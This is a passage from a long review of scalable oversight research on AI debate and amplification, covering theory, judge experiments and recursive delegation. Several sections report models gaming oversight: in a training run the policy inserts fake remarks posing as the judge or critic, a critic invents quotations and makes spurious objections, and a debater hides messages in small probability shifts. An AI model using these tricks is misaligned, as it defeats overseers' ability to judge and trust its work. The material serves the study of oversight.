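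|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority needed | 17 | 4 | 64 |
| 60 of 99 true, majority needed | 11 | 6 | 216 |
| 55 of 99 true, majority needed | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 true, all needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable decomposition and answer its subclaims. An honest Bob wins with high probability if the debate runs often enough. Neither has to adapt to the other's strategy, and the guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average over many. Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, whereas in the prime-counting game he had to know which subclaim was false.

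### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker must consult human judgment at least about ρ^d times to reliably tell a true claim from a false one. With fewer consultations, a liar can put the false answers where the checker is unlikely to test them. When ρ^d is 64, for example, the checker needs at least 63 consultations to be right 99% of the time. The limit holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

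The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so the bound applies to computation as well as human labor. In the four-level question tree, if each answer is right only when all ten of its subquestions are answered correctly, ρ is 10 and the checker must examine about 10,000 questions, which is the entire bottom level.

Because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels, more computation alone helps little with questions that lack stable decompositions. A more capable Alice can help if she finds a stable decomposition that a weaker model would have missed, since the bound depends on the best one available. Many empirical questions may have one, because their evidence comes from many sources. Questions that require a long chain of reasoning, with each step relying on the one before, are harder.

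The bound also assumes that debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking one question at a time or predicting the answers. Computer scientists have found much more powerful ways to check a calculation when they can inspect the program behind it, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgment this way. They also describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), who need no second debater if the calculation tolerates a small share of wrong judgments or if the judgments follow a certain algebraic pattern. Better rules might also make use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

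### Steering the judge without lying

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) object in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that we can know a verdict is correct and still know little about what else the judge learned from the debate. Suppose two models debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice, the model arguing that it is unsafe, can win with evidence about the design or with evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. If she wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew, she can choose the maintenance evidence without saying anything false or risking a loss.

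The rules of doubly-efficient debate tolerate small errors in Alice's probability estimates, so she can shift every estimate slightly up or down to signal a hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning changes by less than two percentage points. The amount of information she is guaranteed to leak this way grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift. When K is 1, the largest shift this analysis covers is about 0.04 percentage points, and the leak might take millions of rounds to become substantial. Leaks could be much faster in ordinary language, where choosing which true facts to mention can convey a lot in a few sentences.

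Holland and colleagues propose a partial fix in which Bob may also object if Alice's estimates lean the same way over many rounds. Examining 10,000 rounds together reveals biases about 100 times smaller than examining one does, but the judge has more to check. The fix works against steady shifts but doesn't stop Alice from choosing her evidence selectively, as in the bridge example.

### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

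The theorems above describe debaters who already know how the judge decides. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this setting, rewarding debaters for winning can fail.

In one of their examples, the same question comes up every round and has two possible answers. Alice can use a good argument, which always leads the judge to the true answer, or a bad one, which leads the judge to accept whatever Bob replies. Neither debater knows which argument is which. If Bob tries to minimize his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because an Alice with the right answer and the good argument would beat him every time. He may as well agree with her. Alice has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob agrees with her then,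 she wins and has no reason to change, so she keeps giving the wrong answer in every round.

Lechner and colleagues fix this example by not counting debates that Bob couldn't have won against him. Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But in another example, opposed debaters can still get half of the answers wrong under this scoring, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake because they can choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict. Cooperation has a drawback for oversight, because debaters were made to compete so that one would expose the other's lies. Two models that cooperate toward the wrong goal would have no such check.

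Wrong verdicts may be an even bigger problem. Suppose debaters would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the debaters in some cases make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k, even if they cooperate. With d = 50 and k = 100, that is on the order of 5,000. A learner who saw the answers directly, k of them wrong, would make roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, and real judges may be easier to learn from.

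Still, human judges make many errors, as Wen and colleagues' experiments showed. The guarantees for doubly-efficient debate and its successors don't cover these systematic errors, because they define the correct answer by how people judge the final steps. If people consistently misjudge those steps, an honest debater who follows the rules will defend the wrong answer.

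## Debate in practice: experiments with judges and with training

Most experiments on debate measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict after existing models argue. A few train models on the judge's verdicts and check whether the models' own answers improve, which was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, or with letting the judge answer alone.

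### Early results

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Julian Michael describes a typical set-up in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue before a judge who hasn't, and they can show the judge verified quotes. The judge picks one of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

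The first experiments had mixed results, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues review in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people argue for one or two turns before human judges, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that model debaters could help a judge who couldn't see the text being debated, and that more persuasive debaters helped more.

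*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to subjects such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy, but on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters, again on QuALITY.

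This pattern partly fits the idea that debate was limited by the debaters' skill. Skilled people succeeded where GPT-4 failed, and judges did better as model debaters became more persuasive. But hiding the text from the judge makes the judge's job unusually easy, because a debater can supply the missing fact by quoting the decisive sentence. A person overseeing a more capable system might have every page and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and the early gains are little evidence that debate would help in that situation.

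### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hiding text from the judge. A strong model tries to solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its position. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

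| Debaters | Judge | Task | Tasks the judge can solve alone | Judge's score with debate, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
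| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot from debate as a judge although it could solve only one puzzle in eight, so a judge doesn't have to be good at the task. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and mostly summarized the critic's disagreement. Because both conditions failed together in these pairs, five pairs can't show which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

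Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a policy to produce more of them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

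### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when a policy has a whole training run to learn what the judge accepts. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it. The team had the correct answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure progress.

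In the comparison runs, the policy plays only Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the ordinary way of training with a model judge. In the debate runs, the same policy also plays Bob, who criticizes the solution before the judge decides. The judge gives eight independent verdicts. If six favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Both players can reason in private before they write. A final run replaces the judge with the correct answers to estimate the best achievable result.

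On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by using the weak judge, or about 45%. There were three runs without debate, four with it and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher. They warn that this probability is too high because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

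Accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it:

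MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of them and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.20.

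The judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. In the transcripts from training without Bob, Alice began adding comments that posed as remarks by the judge or by Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice didn't learn to fake comments, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

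Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable. Two simpler remedies did worse than ordinary training. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it had to choose the better of two solutions. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for exceeding them. This kept the game balanced, but a word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

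Instructions to be honest had little effect on Bob. The standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to important errors. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just as he did under a prompt that told him to argue against Alice. Some of his objections pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

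The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With her reply, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the normal judge, where the reply had made no difference.

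The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, while Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. Her solutions still improved, so training can produce better answers even when the debate is dishonest. This may be acceptable if developers discard the debate and keep only the solutions. But the same model plays both Alice and Bob, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether Bob's habits carry over to other tasks.

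Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a parallel experiment, also with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A likely explanation is that training compares attempts at the same problem, so better answers can still score higher if spurious objections lower all the scores by about the same amount. The policy in the Wells experiment, a Qwen3-30B model, could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, and they chose harder problems for their own runs to avoid the same issue.

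Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she came to answer correctly despite the instruction, with or without Bob, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is a mild test of misalignment, because a model that learned to deceive during earlier training may be much harder to change than one that was only told to give wrong answers.

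### What debate training costs

Debate slowed training for two reasons. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, while the other half trained Bob's critiques. The team also used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable with two players, so each step changed the model less. Kenton and colleagues report that debate took longer to reach its peak but don't say how many times longer. If both changes slow progress in proportion, debate needs about eight times as many steps. Each step also takes more compute, since Bob has to reason and write, and the judge has more to read.

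A developer's overhead depends on the share of its total budget that goes to this kind of training. If the share is 10%, making this training eight times more expensive raises the total cost by a factor of 1.7. With training computation growing fivefold a year, that puts the developer about four months behind a rival with the same budget. If the share is 50%, the factor is 4.5 and the delay is about 11 months. The extra training is expensive but far from prohibitive, and users pay nothing extra afterwards. Separate models for Alice and Bob would stop them from interfering with each other's learning but double the memory needed.

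### Whether the critic needs training

Debate would be cheaper if only Alice had to be trained. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-N, which imitates training without changing the model. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They imitated training Alice by favoring the solutions that the judge scored highest, and training Bob by favoring the most damaging critiques. This takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, and each further round would multiply the number of calls again.

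On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. On those proofs, extra thinking time helped more than debate. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference on any of the three kinds of problem.

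In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than Alice alone, which suggests that Bob has to learn alongside her. The results may differ because best-of-N selects among answers to a single question, so it can't show a trick that a model learns on one problem and then uses on all the others. Such tricks seem to spread easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic may therefore miss the tricks that Alice develops over a long training run, even if it catches ordinary mistakes.

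The best-of-N result also comes from only 28 questions, too few to detect small gains from a better critic. To save money, Gould and colleagues turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Without it, the critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

### People and models as judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* left open whether debate works on judges who already hold a view. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to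 100 words each.

Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single consultant left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual accuracy after a debate was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, which may have made some of the improvement easier.

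Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Most of the larger models already answered around 85% or more of the questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. This makes the contrast in the study's title less clear than it sounds.

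Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give model judges a false belief, imitating a person who starts out wrong. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Model judges therefore differ greatly in how well they resist their own preconceptions.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was the only one right gave in to the other two during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was the only one wrong. Panels of seven judges from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, which may be why they persuade each other so easily.

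Debaters can deliberately exploit human judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers knew the correct answer to each debate and gave one side a rhetorical strategy designed to trigger a bias. Human judges tended to take that side. The researchers kept only debates in which the strategy had already swayed a model judge, so the result doesn't show how often such strategies work.

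### Cooperation instead of competition

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a cooperative alternative to debate. Two expert models that disagree about an exam question look together for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weak judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer. On 620 difficult questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. On each question, one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50% on average.

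Debate did badly here, but the comparison makes cooperation look better than it was. Judges who read independent arguments from both experts scored 57.0%, and always trusting the better expert would have scored 64.6%. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the experts rather than the judge almost always determined the result. In tests with stronger judges, debate came out about three points ahead, which suggests that those judges could learn something from the opposing arguments.

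Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, but an overseer often needs to find out whether they are. Even honest experts can agree on a wrong answer. Dishonest experts would have no opponent to expose them, as was the case for the cooperating debaters that Lechner and colleagues studied.

### Which failures better models can fix

Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the critic's ability from the judge's. They stopped training Alice and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers. Bob learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether Alice was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. He could recognize wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

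Critics should miss fewer errors as models improve. GPT-4's poor debating in 2023 was probably due to missed errors, and the most capable pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested were the ones that benefited. Both results are consistent with a capability limit that newer models have partly removed.

Making debaters better doesn't fix a judge who favors long critiques or believes invented quotations, and better debaters may discover these weaknesses sooner. Developers can use a stronger model as judge, which should help, since the normal judge was much harder to exploit than the weakened one. They can't upgrade human judges in the same way, so part of the problem with human judges is a human-input limit, although Michael and colleagues' error analysis suggests that training would make them more accurate.

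Nearly all of these experiments let the debaters argue freely in ordinary language. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine the limits of this approach in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Stricter rules might make debate depend less on the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under one such set of rules, prover-estimator debate. They report a problem with the incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

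Nearly all the tasks also had answers that researchers could check, such as a number, a program that passes its tests or the right option in an exam. Researchers need such tasks to measure whether debate works, and Gould and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on harder ones. Success on them is weaker evidence that debate would work on fuzzy tasks such as safety assessments, where a judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

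Mathematics may also put debate at a disadvantage because a flawed solution can still end in the right number. The judge in Google DeepMind's experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Even after Bob has exposed a real mistake, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

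## Amplification: answering hard questions by splitting them up

In debate, a judge may still have to solve the problem after a critic exposes a real mistake. In iterated amplification, the overseer works on the problem from the start, with help from copies of the model.

### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. One person's quick opinion would be a poor training signal, and waiting to see which system works better would take about ten years. So the person, H, splits the question and asks which design serves more people, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Separate copies of the model, X, answer these subquestions. H weighs the answers and picks a design. Developers then train X to predict H's decision from the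 original question alone.

X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then give simple subquestions to copies of X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. As this repeats, H with the copies stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps improving. Each round needs only one level of splitting, because the copies answer their subquestions directly.

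A person would be too slow to do this for every training question, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. H′ and X generate the training data together. H keeps supplying new examples because the answers H′ works with change as X improves.

The loop has no set of correct answers to check against, so only H's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the replies define a good answer. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn H's values along with the skill.

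### HCH, the ideal version

In 2016 Christiano had described the ideal that this process approaches, which he called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer a person would give if they could ask HCH any subquestion. This forms an endless tree of people, in which the person at the top sends each subquestion to a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies.

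Each round of training adds one level to the tree that X imitates. If H asks ten subquestions each time, a perfectly trained X imitates one unaided person after the first round, a team of 11 after the second and a team of 11,111 after the fifth. The question tree described earlier also has 11,111 nodes, but here nobody has to run the whole tree.

The safety argument is that each person in the tree does a small piece of work they understand. If they mean well and can do their pieces, the whole tree should give well-meant and competent answers. This requires that hard questions can be split into pieces a person can handle, and that X stays faithful to the tree throughout training.

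### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles with exact answers, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. In one puzzle, X sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. For 63 shuffles, H asks where the item is after 31, asks where an item in that position would be after 31 more, and looks up the last move. Questions about 31 shuffles split into questions about 15, and so on down to two or three shuffles, which H can look up move by move.

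X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed H to demonstrate how to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions per puzzle. At three minutes each, a person would need 1,200 hours to split 24,000 questions and 500,000 hours to provide ten million answers. Amplification can therefore considerably reduce the human input needed, provided that splitting questions is much easier to learn than answering them.

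The computation per question roughly doubled. Producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls to X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the data took about as much computation as training on it. This doubling is small compared with the overhead of a full question tree.

But in these experiments H was a short program that always split the puzzles correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this couldn't show whether people can split interesting questions, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and suggested that imitating H might require "a high-quality language model". Language models weren't good enough for this in 2018, when OpenAI had not yet released even GPT-2.

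### Trials with people and with books

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied whether people can work this way. It used the term factored cognition for a group solving a complex task when each member sees only a small part of it. In an experiment Ought described in early 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They exposed some false claims by identifying implausible steps in the arguments for them. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of only a few steps.

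OpenAI used decomposition to summarize whole books in 2021. A program cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then summarized groups of summaries until only one was left. Evaluators could check a summary against the short text it came from, so they could give feedback without reading the book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries six out of seven, similar to the average human-written summary, and about 15% five out of seven.

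Many of the other summaries read like lists of events, partly because GPT-3 made mistakes that later steps built on, and partly because the book was split in a fixed way. If a detail in chapter two becomes important only in chapter twenty, the summary of chapter two will probably leave it out, and no later step can recover it. A better model would make fewer mistakes but would still lose such details unless it could choose how to split the book and return to earlier chapters.

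### Models that split their own tasks

Models can now do both. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming session instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The model sees only the text's length and its beginning. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, sends pieces to copies of a model and combines their replies. With more levels of recursion, the copies can split up their own pieces in the same way.

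They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answering the subquestions. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no copies | One level of copies | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0 (too long to read) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Label and count nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
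| Find pairs of entries that fit a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from letting the model search the text with code, which is useful but isn't amplification. Copies of the model made a large difference on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on almost every entry and a program can't classify the entries by itself. The pair task cost 33 cents per question with one level of copies, only about twice the 16 cents it cost with GPT-5 alone.

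*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that recursion can also make answers much worse. Without recursion, DeepSeek always found a phrase in a long text, and took 3.6 seconds. With two levels of recursion, it succeeded 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. Once, when asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Each test had only 20 questions, so small differences mean little. But the drop in Kimi K2's score on the counting task was large, from 86.6 to 55.0.

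*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest drop. When GPT-5.1 applied an airline's baggage rules, its accuracy was 0.863 with all the rules in the prompt and 0.125 in a recursive setup, where it could call copies of itself. On calculations of US federal tax, accuracy fell from 0.543 to 0.114. Moving the rules out of the prompt didn't cause the drop, because GPT-5.1 scored 0.889 on the baggage questions in a different agent program that let it search the rules itself. Dou and colleagues had switched off its extended reasoning and capped the recursive setup at 10 rounds and 50 calls to copies, and a more generous setup might do better. But rules like these are also hard to split. A fee can depend on a definition or an exception elsewhere in the text, so a copy that sees only one passage can apply it correctly and still get the fee wrong.

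### Learning to delegate

None of the models in these comparisons had been trained to delegate. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) taught this skill with reinforcement learning in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. Copies of the same model work at every level of delegation, and each is rewarded for completing the task it was given. In a crafting game, where making one item requires making others first, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks of medium difficulty. It then solved 88% of hard tasks, compared with 20% for a model trained on the same game without delegating.

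Delegation also raised accuracy from 24% to 40% on research questions that require a chain of web searches. But on questions that both versions could answer, the recursive one took 18 times as long. Copies ran in parallel for 84% of the delegated tasks in the crafting game, but for only 1.6% in the web searches, where each step usually needed the result of the one before.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) show that whether the recursive setup helps depends on the model. On eight sets of long tasks, it lowered the average score of an older open model, Qwen3-30B, from 22.6 to 15.3, but raised that of the newer Qwen3.8-27B from 30.5 to 46.1. Training on examples of good delegation raised the newer model's score further, to 58.5. When given four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next, this trained model, RLM-27B, completed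 all four 55.2% of the time. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%.

These results suggest that the obstacle was partly a lack of capability, which better models and targeted training have started to fix. But finding a good way to split a task is still difficult. RLM-27B had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which worked out a method for each kind of task and built practice versions of the task. When Qwen3.8-27B practiced on a set of shorter tasks without this help, its average score rose by only 2.4 points.

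### A million steps without an error

Even a good decomposition fails if its parts are unreliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models working alone nearly always fail beyond five or six disks.

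Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the disk positions, the previous move and the strategy to follow. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the right move wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong move wins, and the probability is p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse. Since we can pair all possible sequences in this way, these are also the odds that the right move wins. The chance of getting one step right is therefore 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If errors at different steps are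 independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

When each vote is 99% accurate, the odds in favor of the right move are 99^k to 1. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10^−4577 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 3 × 10^−47 | 2.0 |
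| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |

The change is so abrupt because the puzzle has about a million steps. With k = 3, we should expect about one wrong move in the whole solution, and with k = 4 about a hundredth of one.

This reliability takes little extra compute. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. Raising k by one makes wrong moves about 99 times rarer, which is enough for a task 99 times longer. The required k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows as s ln s. A million-step task takes about four times as many calls as it would with one call per step, and a hundred-million-step task takes about five times as many.

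Small steps are essential to this result. When one call produces many moves, two answers count as the same vote only if every move matches. At 99% accuracy per move and the same k, asking for 100 moves per call makes the solution about 2.7 times as expensive, and asking for 1,000 makes it about 23,000 times as expensive.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. About one in a thousand of its short answers was wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The same voting could make the question tree discussed earlier reliable. With 99.9% accuracy at each of its 11,111 nodes, the chance of no mistake was about 1 in 67,000. Requiring a lead of two votes at each node would raise that chance to about 99%, at roughly twice the cost.

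That calculation assumes the errors are nearly independent. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one step. With k = 3 the right answer wins that vote only 23% of the time, and with k = 4 only 16%, so extra votes make failure more likely. One such step among a million is enough to ruin the solution. Meyerson and colleagues found a few steps with unusually high error rates, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by throwing away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the reasoning in a rambling answer has often gone wrong.

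Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the decomposition, so the model only had to carry out a strategy that a short program could follow. Most questions people would want to ask an advanced AI system come without such a strategy. Votes are also easy to count when the answer is a move in a puzzle, but two reports on whether a model is safe will rarely match word for word, so another model would have to decide whether they agree.

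### Better answers and trustworthy answers

Recursive models and MAKER are meant to produce better answers, whereas amplification is meant to produce answers people have good reason to trust. In the 2018 loop, a person decides how to split each question and what to conclude from the replies. A recursive language model makes both decisions itself, and nobody reads most of the intermediate work. In tests by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, Qwen3-30B called copies of itself an average of 697 times per task. If the model has learned the wrong goal, every copy has that goal too.

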